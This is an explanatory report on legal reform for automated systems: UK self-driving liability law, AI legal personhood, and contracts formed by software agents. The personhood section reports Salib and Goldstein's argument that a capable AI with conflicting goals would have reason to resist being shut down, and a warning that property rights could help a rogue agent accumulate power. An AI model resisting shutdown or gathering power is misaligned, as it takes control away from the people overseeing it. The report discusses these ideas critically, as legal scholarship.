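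The UK government asked the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, two public bodies that recommend legal reforms, to work out who should answer for offences. They held three consultations from 2018 and received 404 written responses. Their report, *Automated Vehicles* (January 2022), recommends a complete scheme for a new act of Parliament, whereas the Volpe Center had listed problems in American rules and left the solutions to the regulators.

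### Sorting the driver's duties

*Background to LCCP No 240 / SLCDP No 166*, which accompanied the Commissions' first consultation, lists 71 road traffic offences and examines who is liable for them. The offences had accumulated over some 90 years, so there was little consistency in who was liable. Some apply to the driver, while others apply to anyone who "uses" a vehicle, is "in charge" of it or parks it.

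The wording was therefore a poor guide to which duties software could take over. Only drivers must see that children wear seat belts, a duty that has nothing to do with steering. Stopping is part of driving, but the ban on stopping on a motorway carriageway applies to everyone who uses the motorway. A search for the word "driver", like the Volpe team's first scan of the car standards, would have misclassified both rules.

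The Commissions instead looked at what each duty requires someone to do. An offence arises from "dynamic driving" if it breaches a duty to watch the road and respond with the controls, by steering, braking, accelerating, signalling or turning on lights. Speeding and careless driving are dynamic offences, but driving without insurance and using an unroadworthy vehicle are not.

Some duties had to be split between the system and a person. After a crash, a driver must stop, exchange details and in some cases report the accident to the police. Only stopping is dynamic. Straying into a bus lane is the system's fault, but the person who chose the destination must pay the London congestion charge. If the car halts by itself in a bad place, that counts as driving, but a person who gets out and leaves it there has parked it.

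Dangerous driving was harder to split, because a driver can commit it before the car moves. In *R v Crossman*, a man set off with a poorly secured load on his trailer, and the load fell off and killed a pedestrian. The court convicted him of causing death by reckless driving, the forerunner of today's offence of causing death by dangerous driving. If the person in a self-driving car had complete immunity from dangerous driving, someone who did the same would face only a minor charge of using a vehicle in a dangerous condition, with a maximum penalty of a £2,500 fine and three penalty points, even if somebody died. To avoid creating this loophole, the Commissions recommended a new offence for users of self-driving cars, with penalties similar to those for dangerous driving.

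They had missed loading offences altogether in their consultation papers. Logistics UK, a freight trade association, pointed out the omission.

### Three parties in place of the driver

The Commissions divided the driver's duties among three parties. The *user-in-charge* is a person sitting where they could drive while the system drives. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which Parliament based largely on the report, defines this person as "in position to exercise control" of the vehicle but not controlling it. The *authorised self-driving entity* is the manufacturer or developer that puts the vehicle forward for approval and answers for how it drives. A vehicle that can travel without a user-in-charge also needs a *licensed operator*, an organisation that oversees its journeys.

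The table shows where the report sends the main duties.

| Duty | Car with a user-in-charge | Car without one |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, signals, lane choice, stopping after a crash | Company | Company |
| Insurance | User | Operator |
| Roadworthiness | User, at first | Operator |
| Securing the load | User | Operator |
| Tolls and charges | User | Operator |
| Exchanging details and reporting a crash | User | Depends on the operator's licence |
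| Children's seat belts | User | Depends on the operator's licence |
| Dealing with a problem the system cannot handle | User, when the car asks | Operator's staff, when the car alerts them |

The duty to keep a car roadworthy may later shift partly to the company. Cars increasingly detect their own faults, and the Commissions wanted ministers to have the power to transfer some of this duty.

The user-in-charge may have to drive at short notice, so he or she must be sober and have a licence and adequate eyesight. A group of drunk friends could avoid these requirements by all sitting in the passenger seats. The Commissions proposed making it an offence to ride in a car that needs a user-in-charge and has none. Some respondents objected that this could criminalise a child, or a blind passenger who did not know the driving seat was empty. The final version covers only people who knew, or ought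 to have known, that the car needed a user-in-charge and lacked one.

The Commissions had also suggested that a user-in-charge could stand outside the car, in direct sight of it. The Faculty of Advocates, which represents Scottish barristers, doubted that such a person could regain control. The Commissions dropped the idea, so a person in a remote control room cannot be a user-in-charge either. The operator is responsible in that case, because an employee cannot supply a reliable data link or decide how many cars to watch. The IMO, by contrast, let one named master run a ship from ashore.

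### Immunity, and the demand that ends it

While the system is engaged, the user-in-charge cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives. The Commissions based this immunity on research showing that people are bad at monitoring a task passively. Someone whose attention has wandered cannot respond well to a sudden hazard, and the Commissions thought it wrong to punish them for a poor response.

The Commissions applied this principle more strictly than other countries had. German law expects the user to react to "obvious circumstances", and French law expects the user to react to emergency vehicles, even without a signal from the car. The Commissions rejected both duties, since a user who is deaf or playing loud music may not hear a siren. Under their scheme, users would not be allowed to sleep, but they would have to respond only to a *transition demand*, the car's signal that the user must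 take over. The signal should combine sight, sound and vibration and give the user enough time to understand what is happening on the road. Research reviews suggested that ten seconds might be adequate, but the evidence was not clear.

If the user does nothing before the time runs out, the immunity ends and the user has a driver's liabilities. Ignoring the demand is not an offence in itself, so a user whose car then parks safely at the roadside has done nothing illegal. If the car stops in a motorway lane instead, the user may be guilty of careless or even dangerous driving. Two equally inattentive users could therefore face very different penalties because one has a car that is better at stopping safely. The Commissions accepted this as a way for the penalties to shrink as the technology improves.

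Several respondents asked about users who miss the demand because of a heart attack or stroke. The Commissions first thought that general criminal law would protect these users. On closer examination, they found that it usually produced the right result, but in a complex and uncertain way. They recommended a specific defence for Scotland, while the Law Commission was to look at the problem more widely in England and Wales.

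Another dispute concerned mistakes that the user inherits from the car. If the car turns the wrong way into a one-way street and the user takes over, the user is immediately driving illegally. The Commissions proposed a defence for anyone who could not have avoided the offence, but the Bar Council, which represents barristers in England and Wales, thought this too demanding. The CertiCAV project, which worked on testing automated vehicles, described a user who looks up, sees an imminent collision and grabs the wheel. That user's best effort may be worse than that of a driver who has been watching all along. The Commissions agreed, and changed the test to what one could reasonably expect of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances. Part 2 of the Act contains a similar test.

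The law firm DAC Beachcroft and the consultancy KPMG wanted to withhold immunity from people who switch the system on in unsuitable conditions. France does this by requiring users to follow the system's terms of use. The Commissions replied that manufacturers could then write ever longer terms, such as a ban on use in "heavy rain", and leave the user to judge how heavy the rain was. They preferred to require systems that will not switch on in conditions they cannot handle. But they agreed to deny immunity to people who trick the system, for example by putting a weight on the driving seat or pointing a hairdryer at a temperature sensor.

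### Why the company faces a regulator

The Commissions chose to have a regulator deal with the company rather than keep the existing offences and prosecute the company in place of the driver. When a self-driving car does something that would be an offence if a human driver did it, the regulator investigates, hears the company's explanation and decides on a sanction. The company would get no automatic fine, whereas a human who stops in a box junction can expect a £130 penalty.

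The Commissions wanted a "no-blame safety culture" in which companies learn from mistakes. They expected most infractions to come from missed signs or out-of-date maps, which a company can correct once it knows about them. Repeated small fines would probably do little to change a large manufacturer's behaviour, and the same fault may be present in thousands of cars. The regulator would be able to issue warnings and fines, order the company to fix a fault, and make it compensate people it had inconvenienced, such as bus passengers delayed by cars in a bus lane. In serious cases, the company could lose its authorisation, which resembles disqualifying a driver but could stop every car of that type from driving itself.

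In the first consultation, 84 of the 101 people and organisations that answered the question agreed with the plan and six disagreed. Industry was more worried about how the regulator would use its powers. The developer Five AI warned that a specific order, such as one requiring a particular software change, might fix one fault and cause another. Oxbotica, another developer, doubted that the regulator would have the expertise to choose what to order. The Commissions accepted that on technical matters the regulator should state the result it wants and let the company decide how to achieve it.

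Deaths are the hardest case for a no-blame system. English and Scots law has eight offences of causing death or serious injury by driving, and nobody commits them while a car is driving itself. Some respondents pointed out that the public wants to see bad drivers punished and is unlikely to accept the same behaviour from a machine. The Commissions proposed reserving the criminal law mainly for companies that withhold safety information from the regulator or mislead it, with a more serious offence if the concealed problem causes a death. For example, a company might hide tests showing that its sensors failed to detect a cyclist and a pedestrian at night. If the same weakness later made a car hit a tree in the dark and killed its occupants, the more serious offence would apply. Senior managers who knew about the concealment could also be prosecuted.

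This gives companies a strong reason to be honest, but less reason to fear the consequences of honest mistakes. A company that disclosed everything, won authorisation and then released a car that killed someone would have committed none of these offences. Bereaved families may find that hard to accept, although the insurer has to compensate victims without a conviction or proof that anyone was at fault.

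The authorisation stage also replaces the driving test, which the American car standards lacked. The authority must be satisfied that the system can drive safely and legally with nobody monitoring it. The Commissions considered how safe is safe enough to be a political question, so they left it to ministers. Respondents who wanted a percentage improvement on human drivers suggested figures from 5 to 75 percent.

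### A red light, before and after

Suppose a camera photographs a car driving through a red light at a junction while its automated system is engaged and the woman in the driving seat is reading a book.

Under the law before the Act, she is the driver. The police write to the car's registered keeper, find out who was at the wheel and can prosecute her. It does not help her that the software was steering, and she may also face a charge of careless driving because of the book.

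With the Act fully in force and the system authorised, the letter still goes to the registered keeper, who replies that the car was driving itself. The car's records should show when the system was on. The woman has committed no offence, because running the light was a matter of how the car drove. The police pass the case to the regulator, which asks the company what went wrong. If an update has made every car of that model misread one type of signal, the regulator can order the company to correct them all. It might also impose a financial penalty. The woman would still be liable if she had no insurance, or if a child in the back was not wearing a seat belt.

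If the car had issued a transition demand, asking her to take over, and the time ran out just before the junction, she would be liable for the red light even if she was still reading. If she took over in time but was too close to stop, she would have a defence as long as she drove as well as a careful and competent driver could be expected to in that position. If the car had been authorised to travel without a user-in-charge, she would have been a passenger and never responsible for the light.

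### What is in force

The Act became law on 20 May 2024, but the scheme for authorising self-driving cars has not started. The law firm CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation. Until then, nobody can be a user-in-charge, because the role exists only in an authorised vehicle. The woman in the red-light case would still be prosecuted. A consultation on ten draft safety principles closed in September 2026. In July the government laid regulations on marketing terms before Parliament, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*. The Commissions had wanted to stop companies from calling a car "self-driving" without authorisation, because a buyer who believed the label might stop watching the road and have no immunity.

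The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 brought the Act's permits for automated passenger services into force early, on 15 May 2026. Taxi and bus law assumes that a responsible person is in the vehicle. The Commissions thought this might deter some companies, which would fear needing licences they could not obtain, but might also let a determined company exploit gaps in the law to run an unlicensed service. This report therefore classes the assumption as both a barrier and a loophole.

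A taxi driver also helps frail passengers from the front door to the car, reassures anxious ones and can discourage passengers from abusing each other. The Commissions admitted that little was known about how to provide this help and protection without a driver. They therefore recommended temporary permits that would require each service to publish what it learned about safety and accessibility. Taxi-like services would also need the consent of the local licensing authority. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) considers criteria for this consent, including accessibility and the safeguarding of passengers.

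London's first robotaxi service uses ordinary private hire licences rather than the new permits, so the law still requires a human in each car (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). The British developer Wayve supplies the cars to Uber.

### Two American approaches

The American law professor Bryant Walker Smith had asked a narrower question in 2012, which was whether any law prohibited driverless cars in the United States. Newspapers and Wikipedia were then describing them as illegal in most or all of the country. *Automated Vehicles are Probably Legal in the United States* (Smith, 2014), the updated version of his study, covers the 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic, the federal vehicle rules and the vehicle codes of all fifty states. Smith started from the principle that "everything is permitted unless prohibited" and concluded that automated driving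 was "probably legal".

This method requires anyone who claims that a machine is illegal to prove it, which helps correct the assumption that new things need permission. But it finds only the most severe barriers. Smith recognised that existing law might still discourage automated vehicles or complicate their use. He also told a reporter, in Stanford CIS's *When Regulating Self-Driving Cars, Who's at the Wheel?*, that much depended on interpretation and on how officials chose to enforce the law. States with similar rules could reach opposite conclusions about whether the cars were legal, depending on whether they welcomed them.

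Smith's question also does not cover what happens when a lawful driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Piedmont Exedra's *Self-driving cars could receive notices of traffic violations under new law* reports that in September 2025, when the cars were already in service in California, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car with nobody in it and had to contact the company instead of ticketing a driver. NHTSA had told Google in 2016 that software could be the driver under federal vehicle standards, but that did not give police a person to fine.

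Since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to a car's manufacturer. *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), says that an officer who sees a violation may tell the car's remote operator that a notice will follow. The manufacturer must report the notice to the DMV, which then investigates and decides what the manufacturer has to fix. If the manufacturer cannot fix the problem, the DMV may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit, The Washington Times (2026) reports.

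California's notices work more like the British scheme, although Fox LA's *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* describes them as mirroring the consequences for human drivers. The legislation sets no punishment for a notice, so a maker is not automatically penalised when its car runs a red light. The effect of a notice depends largely on how readily the department uses its power over permits. Suspending a large robotaxi fleet over a few red lights would be drastic, and California's law has no equivalent of the range of smaller penalties that the Commissions designed for such cases.

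## Studies of whether AI could be a legal person

The British reviewers divided the driver's duties among people and companies and gave none to the software, which is not a legal person. A legal person is an entity, such as a human or a company, that the law allows to hold rights and duties. Scholars, legislators and judges have considered whether software could be one, and their studies amount to an audit of the single word "person". US federal statutes generally use that word to cover companies and partnerships as well as individuals, and thousands of provisions depend on it. If it also covered AI agents, many of those provisions would change at once. For example, the trucking rule that "no person" may drive without a licence, which now lapses when software drives, would apply to the software.

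### A bundle of separate capacities

Most lawyers define a legal person as anything that holds, or can hold, rights or duties. The legal philosopher Visa Kurki, in *Legal Personhood* (2023), argues that this definition fails in mixed cases, such as slavery in the American South. Slave states treated enslaved people as property, yet prosecuted them for crimes and let them appeal their convictions. Under the usual definition, those rights and duties would make enslaved people legal persons, but they were not.

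Under Kurki's alternative, the Bundle Theory, legal personhood is a collection of separable parts. The passive parts include protection of life and body, the ability to own property, access to the courts and immunity from being owned. A baby has all of these, though someone else has to exercise them. The active parts are the power to make one's own contracts and other legal decisions, and responsibility for one's own crimes and wrongs. Legal persons hold many of the parts but need not hold all. A legislature could therefore let an AI agent own money without making it a crime to switch the agent off.

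Kurki's earlier chapter *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences* (2019) separates two further questions: whether an AI's assets and debts are distinct from its owner's, and whether it can act without the owner's approval. A bank's trading program trades in the bank's name with the bank's money, so it has no assets of its own and every trade binds the bank. A teenager's savings are distinct from her father's, but he may control how she spends them. An AI could be in either position or somewhere between them.

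### An agent that can be copied, altered or deleted

The table tests five of these capacities on an AI agent whose operator can copy, alter or delete it.

| Capacity | What it assumes about the holder | Problem for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Owning | One identifiable holder, with heirs or successors | Two copies have equal claims to one bank account, and deletion leaves it ownerless |
| Contracting | The party that promised will be there to perform | After an update, the software may no longer follow the terms |
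| Suing | A loss of its own, and one voice to settle the claim | Copies may bring the same claim twice or settle it differently |
| Being sued | An address, and assets a court can seize | The software can move abroad and its account can be empty |
| Being punished | Continuity, and something to lose | Deleting one copy achieves little if others carry on |

Companies once posed similar problems, since they have no bodies and can replace all their staff. Leibo and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, point out that registration, designated agents and headquarters make a company "addressable", so others know whom to sue and where to send the papers. A register could do the same for AI. Suppose a purchasing agent has $50,000 and owes a customer a load of timber, and its operator then makes a hundred copies. If the register links the money and the debt to one entry, and one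 digital key controls that entry, the customer is still owed one load and the copies without the key own nothing. But the lasting "person" is then the register entry, and the software is a manager that can be replaced, which makes the arrangement very close to a company.

Registration helps less with punishment. Kurki argues that deterrence doesn't require feelings, because an agent that pursues goals would avoid conduct likely to get it disabled. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) suggests that courts could also take away an agent's money or computing power. Such threats deter an agent only if it considers consequences beyond its current task, expects to get caught, and cannot rely on a copy to finish the job. AI Frontiers accepts that nobody yet knows how much legal incentives would influence an AI system. It is also usually simpler for an operator to correct faulty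 software directly, which a court cannot do to a human offender. Punishing the agent is therefore mainly of interest when nobody is able or willing to correct it.

If some AI systems are conscious, they may deserve passive protections for their own sake. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) argues that their rights should then depend on their nature, not on what people find convenient. Many human rights derive from biological needs, so an AI's rights could be quite different.

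### From a trustee to an "electronic person"

In his 1992 article *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, the American law professor Lawrence Solum tested whether an AI could be a legal person by considering whether it could serve as a trustee, who manages property for someone else's benefit. He imagined an AI that first advises a human trustee on investments, then makes the decisions while the human signs, and finally replaces the human to save the fee. One objection was that an AI could not compensate anyone for its mistakes, and Solum answered that it could be insured. Another was that it would lack the judgment to deal with events the trust's terms did not provide for. Whether that was true depended on how capable AI became.

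Solum also imagined an AI that claimed constitutional rights. He thought there would be good reason to treat it as a person if it behaved like one and cognitive science showed that the behaviour came from processes similar to those in human minds. This claim depended on the AI's nature, whereas insurance was enough in the trustee case.

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". This was a long-term option on a list that also included compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

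Experts in AI, law and other fields replied in a 2018 open letter that legal personality for robots was ethically and legally inappropriate, according to the Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025). They argued that treating a robot like a human would give it human rights, and that the other two existing models, companies and trusts, depend on humans who stand behind them. The Bundle Theory answers the first objection, since companies pay damages without having the full set of human rights. The second is harder to answer, because the proposal was most attractive where no human was clearly responsible.

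Parliament reversed its position in October 2020. It said that changes to liability law should start by making clear that AI systems have no legal personality. It reasoned that the harm they do nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them.

### Personhood as a liability shield

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the best-known case against legal personhood for AI in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). They accept that a legislature could make an AI a legal person, and could give it some rights and duties without others. They object that people would use AI legal persons to escape their own liability, and that nobody could hold the AI to account if it violated human rights.

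Suppose a firm sets up a trading agent as a legal person, gives it $10,000 and collects its profits as fees. If the agent causes losses of $5 million, the victims can recover only $10,000. Something similar happened without AI in 1985, when the International Tin Council, an organisation of governments with its own legal personality, ran out of money while trying to support the price of tin. Britain's highest court later held that creditors could not recover the debts from the member states.

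The best reply is that limited companies already protect their owners in this way, and society accepts it on conditions. The Law Commission notes that an English company must register, name its directors and the people who control it, and file accounts. It expects that AI systems with owners would need similar rules. Legislators could add compulsory insurance. So the objection rules out a carelessly designed status, but not every possible one. But these conditions work partly because directors fear the penalties for breaking them. An AI person with no human directors would have no one to fear those penalties, and supporters of the new status want it most for this kind of AI.

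The Law Commission's paper discusses English law and makes no proposals. It lists three reasons for granting AI legal personality: to fill gaps in liability, to encourage innovation by separating developers from liability, and to give AI systems an incentive to avoid liability themselves. Its reasons against are the "liability shield" and the difficulty of arranging for AI to hold assets. The shield objection describes the same protection for developers as the second reason in favour, but from the victim's point of view.

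The Law Commission doubts that any current system is advanced enough to justify legal personality. Even if one were, a court would still need a standard for judging its conduct. If an AI outperforms doctors at some tasks and does worse at others, it is unclear whether judges should compare it with a reasonable doctor.

### Limited status for a particular purpose

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that giving some AI systems rights would make humans safer. They start with a capable AI whose goals conflict with ours. People have a reason to shut it down, so it has a reason to resist before they do, which gives people more reason to act first. They compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would prefer peace. Rights to own property, make contracts and sue would let the two sides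 trade. Each trade might be small, but an attack by either side would deprive both of future trades.

This is the strongest argument for limited personhood because it doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious. However, the AI would have to believe that its rights will be respected. Property is worth little to an agent that its operator may delete tomorrow, so the bargain might require limits on deletion, which is one of people's main means of control. The AI also has a reason to trade peacefully only while trade is worth more to it than taking what it wants. AI Frontiers warns that property and contracts could help a rogue agent accumulate power, although a sufficiently powerful one might not need them.

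Leibo and colleagues favour a more flexible approach, describing personhood as an "addressable bundle of obligations" that can differ from one type of entity to another. The bundle includes what the entity owes society and what society owes it. They compare AI with rivers and ships. In maritime law, a creditor can bring a claim against a ship itself, and a court can arrest and sell the ship even if its owner is hidden abroad. This works even though a ship cannot fear punishment, because the ship is valuable and hard to duplicate. A single copy of a program is usually neither, so a similar claim against an AI agent would have to reach its money, its computing power or an insurance policy.

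### "Individual" and "author" in the Thaler cases

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler brought cases that required American courts to examine whether the wording of patent and copyright law covers AI systems. He had applied for patents listing his AI system DABUS as the inventor, and had tried to register copyright in a picture, listing another system, the Creativity Machine, as its author.

In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the federal appeals court for patents held that only a human can be an inventor under the Patent Act. The Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which ordinarily means a human being, and also refers to an inventor as "himself or herself". Thaler pointed out that elsewhere the Act says "whoever" infringes a patent is liable, which includes companies. The court answered that an entity's ability to infringe a patent does not show that it can be an inventor. The Supreme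 Court declined to hear the case in 2023. *Mapping the global borderlines of AI-assisted inventions*, by Singh, Sareen and Joshi, reports that patent law in the EU and India also requires a human inventor.

The copyright case was harder because the Copyright Act does not define "author". In 2025 the appeals court in Washington, D.C. looked at whether the Act's other provisions assume a human author. Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, a widow or widower can inherit certain rights, and a transfer of ownership needs a signature, none of which suits a machine. Thaler had a good counterexample, since the Act treats an employer as the author of its employees' work, and the employer may be a company. The court replied that the employer is only "considered" the author under the Act, and that a human being must still have created the work.

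The Supreme Court refused to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026, as Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. The refusal leaves the ruling in place, but the Court could still take up the question in another case. The decisions also don't settle how much a person must contribute to a work made with AI. Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* explains that Thaler gave up the argument that he was the author himself when he named the machine as the author.

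These cases also show that legal personhood would not bring an AI system under every rule written for people. A company is a legal person but cannot be an inventor. If Congress made AI systems legal persons, DABUS would still not be an "individual" under the Patent Act. An auditor would have to check each rule for narrower words like "individual", and for provisions about lifespans or widows, which imply that the rule covers only humans.

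### State laws against AI personhood

Four US states have banned legal personhood for AI: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. AI Frontiers counts similar bills in 12 states. Idaho's law was mainly a reaction to campaigns for the rights of nature and animals, and it also denies personhood to "environmental elements" and animals. Tennessee's law excludes AI systems from the definitions of "human being", "life" and "natural person", according to AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026*. It passed the Senate 26 to 6 and the House 93 to 2.

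Some newer bills, in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin, are more specific. They would declare AI non-sentient and bar it from marrying, owning property, holding corporate office or bearing responsibility for harm. Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored Ohio's bill, has religious reasons but also worries that people could use AI to shield themselves from liability. He wants courts to say that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind", according to News From The States' *What's Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*.

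The bans on AI personhood change little for now, because AI systems are not legal persons anyway. According to AI Frontiers, they mainly prevent judges from recognising AI as a person in future. That aim is reasonable for anyone who thinks a legislature should make such a large change. A later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute, so The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) goes too far in objecting that the laws close the question permanently. A better objection is that a ban doesn't determine who pays when an AI agent causes harm. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?*, a summary of a report on the bills, points out that the law can already hold several parties responsible for one harm. If an agent's developer, operator and user all deny fault, a court in Idaho still has to decide who among them is liable. Declarations that AI is not conscious are harder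 to defend, because whether it is conscious is a scientific question that legislators can't settle by voting.

### Companies run by software

An AI agent may not need to become a legal person if it can act through one, such as a company. The American law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that US company law already allows this. As Kurki's chapter describes it, a founder creates a limited liability company and signs an agreement that the company will do whatever a particular program decides. The founder then withdraws, leaving the company with no members. Under the uniform act on which many states base their laws, such a company is dissolved after 90 days, but Bayern argues that the founder can waive this limit in advance.

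Kurki compares the arrangement before the founder leaves to the Roman *peculium*, a fund that an owner let a slave manage. The slave could trade with it, the owner's liability was limited to its value, and the owner could take it back at any time. Kurki sees the AI-run company at this stage as an extension of its owner. After the founder leaves, nobody can take the company back, and Kurki thinks the AI would then be a legal person. He thinks this would hold even if the AI used the company in ways that clearly harmed its creator and everyone else, though the law would then probably be morally wrong to protect the AI.

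Kurki takes no position on whether Bayern has read the statutes correctly. A court might well regard the 90-day limit as a safeguard against ownerless companies. Other countries have closed the route more firmly. UK law, for example, requires every company to have at least one human director. But the first stage, with a human owner in the background, is much less unusual. AI Frontiers notes that the state bans do not address companies run by non-persons. Even a ban on AI holding corporate office might not apply, since a company can agree to follow a program's output without appointing it to any office.

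So a company can already give an AI agent most of what the table lists as missing, including a name, an address, separate assets and one identity however many copies exist. But it does not give the software a reason to obey the law. As AI Frontiers points out, the threat of penalties influences a company through people who fear prison, lawsuits or angry shareholders. A company run by a program, with its founder absent, has few such people.

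### Duties without personhood

NHTSA accepted in 2016 that software could be the "driver" of Google's self-driving car without suggesting that the software was a legal person. Google would still have had to certify the car. A rule can therefore assign a role to software as long as a person or company is responsible for the software.

Virginia extended its pedestrian rules to delivery robots in one sentence, which gives a robot on the pavement "all the rights and responsibilities applicable to a pedestrian". Some scholars take this to mean that the robots literally have rights. Kurki reads it as shorthand that saves the legislature from repeating every pedestrian rule, and notes that the same statute gives rights to bicycles. Somebody who drove over a robot would presumably have to compensate its owner.

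Legislators can also describe an AI's conduct in law without deciding whether the AI is a legal person. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) calls AI agents "de facto" subjects of law because their conduct either complies with the law or violates it, whatever their legal status. It cites the California and New York laws on advanced AI, which refer to conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. These laws place duties on the developers. Developers can also design agents to follow legal rules even if the agents are not legal persons.

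Some agents have no accountable person behind them, perhaps because the owner has died or because somebody set the agent up to act on its own behalf. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes refusing these agents access instead of giving them personhood. Every agent would need a registered owner and a credential that expires, and participating systems would reject any agent without them. This would protect a bank that checks credentials, but someone who dealt with the agent through a service that doesn't check them could still have a claim and nobody to sue.

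## Contract and consumer rules when software buys and sells

Software can buy and sell without being a legal person, as long as its deals bind someone who is. Rules about buying and selling rely heavily on the parties having minds, though seldom on their having bodies. Courts look at what each side intended and knew, and whether it made a mistake. Under consumer law, buyers should also receive certain information before they decide. If a woman tells a shopping agent to find her a coffee machine, and the agent chooses the shop, the model and when to buy, she may not intend any particular deal or read its terms.

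### Contracts that nobody noticed

American drafters dealt with the problem of intention early, in the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999). Every state except New York has adopted this model statute, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The act was aimed mainly at laws that required paper, and its drafters cite a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston study that found more than 2,500 state laws requiring people to keep their cancelled cheques.

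Section 14 goes further and lets two "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person reviewing each step, form a contract "even if no individual was aware of" what they did. The drafters explain that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. Under Section 15, a message likewise counts as received once it reaches the system that the recipient uses for such messages, whether or not anyone knows it is there.

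This works well for a factory computer that reorders parts when stocks run low, because somebody chose the part and the quantity in advance, but the woman chose only "a coffee machine". The drafters expected that software might one day "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to interpret the definition with that in mind. They also left the terms of the contract and most questions about mistakes to other law.

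Under Section 10, someone who types 1,000 instead of 100 on a seller's website can cancel the order if the site gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must notify the seller promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. The seller cannot remove this right by contract, so it has a good reason to add a confirmation screen.

But the right covers only errors that an individual makes. If her agent orders 1,000, the drafters call this a "system error" and generally leave it to the law of mistake, which gives less protection to a party who was the only one mistaken. The woman therefore loses a protection by delegating the purchase, even though the rule is still in force. The confirmation screen is little help either, because an agent that has misunderstood her request will probably confirm the order.

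### UNCITRAL's check of its own texts

UNCITRAL, whose 1996 model law dealt with rules that assumed paper, started a similar check of its electronic commerce texts in 2022. Its members asked a working group first to collect and revise the existing provisions that apply to automated contracting, and then to develop new ones. UNCITRAL's *Report of Working Group IV (Electronic Commerce)* (2022) describes a concept that the delegates discussed, a "smart warehouse" that forecasts its needs from sensor data and orders its own stock, using software licensed from other companies.

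The delegates found that the older texts were written for direct computer links between trading partners, and later ones for the internet. Rules on when a message arrives relied on the sender and recipient having separate systems, which they may not have if they share a ledger. One definition covered communications between "parties", but the software that generates a message is not a party. These problems were fairly minor, and the larger gaps concerned whose act an automated order is and what a company "knows" when its software processes more data than any person could.

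UNCITRAL adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 for countries to enact. Under it, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no human reviewed it. Unlike the 1996 model law, it does not use functional equivalence. UNCITRAL's guide to the law (2025) explains that automated contracting does not always have a clear equivalent in dealings on paper or in person. The law therefore does not specify what software would have to do to count as having read a term.

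Article 7 determines who is treated as having placed an automated order. The parties can agree on a procedure for deciding this. Otherwise, it is the person who "uses the system for that purpose", even if the result was unexpected. The guide lists factors for identifying that person, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. In the smart warehouse, it would normally be the warehouse company, not the firm that licensed the software to it. Other law governs any claim the company has against that firm.

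Article 8 softens this rule, but countries can leave it out. It prevents the other party from relying on an automated action if the party responsible for the system could not reasonably have expected the action and the other party knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected. Suppose the warehouse suddenly orders ten years' supply of packing tape. A supplier that has sent it a few boxes every month probably ought to realise that something is wrong, but a new supplier might be entitled to hold the company to the order.

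The drafters also considered a general rule for establishing a party's state of mind. One suggestion was to look at how the system was designed and the circumstances in which someone put it into operation. They dropped the idea because national laws and individual cases vary so much, and left the question to judges.

### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

The Singapore Court of Appeal had already faced this question in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed most of the orders that kept its market active. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed those orders. The program lost access to outside prices, and orders on the exchange dried up.

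The trading firm B2C2 used software that fell back on a preset price when it found too few orders to calculate one. The preset price was 10 bitcoin per ether, while the market rate was about 0.04. Quoine's system then calculated that two customers trading with borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. The 13 resulting trades charged the customers about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth roughly 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

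Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the customers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 had known it, or should have. But no person at B2C2 had agreed to the trades individually, so the majority asked instead whether the programmer, Maxime Boonen, had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and whether he had acted to exploit this. They would also have considered anything he learned between writing the program and the trades.

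The majority decided in B2C2's favour. Boonen had set the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect the firm if something unexpected happened, and he had thought a trade at that price unlikely. Asia Law Network cites his email with the subject "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently" as evidence of his good faith. The majority also held that the customers' mistake was about how the exchange would operate, not about the terms of the contracts.

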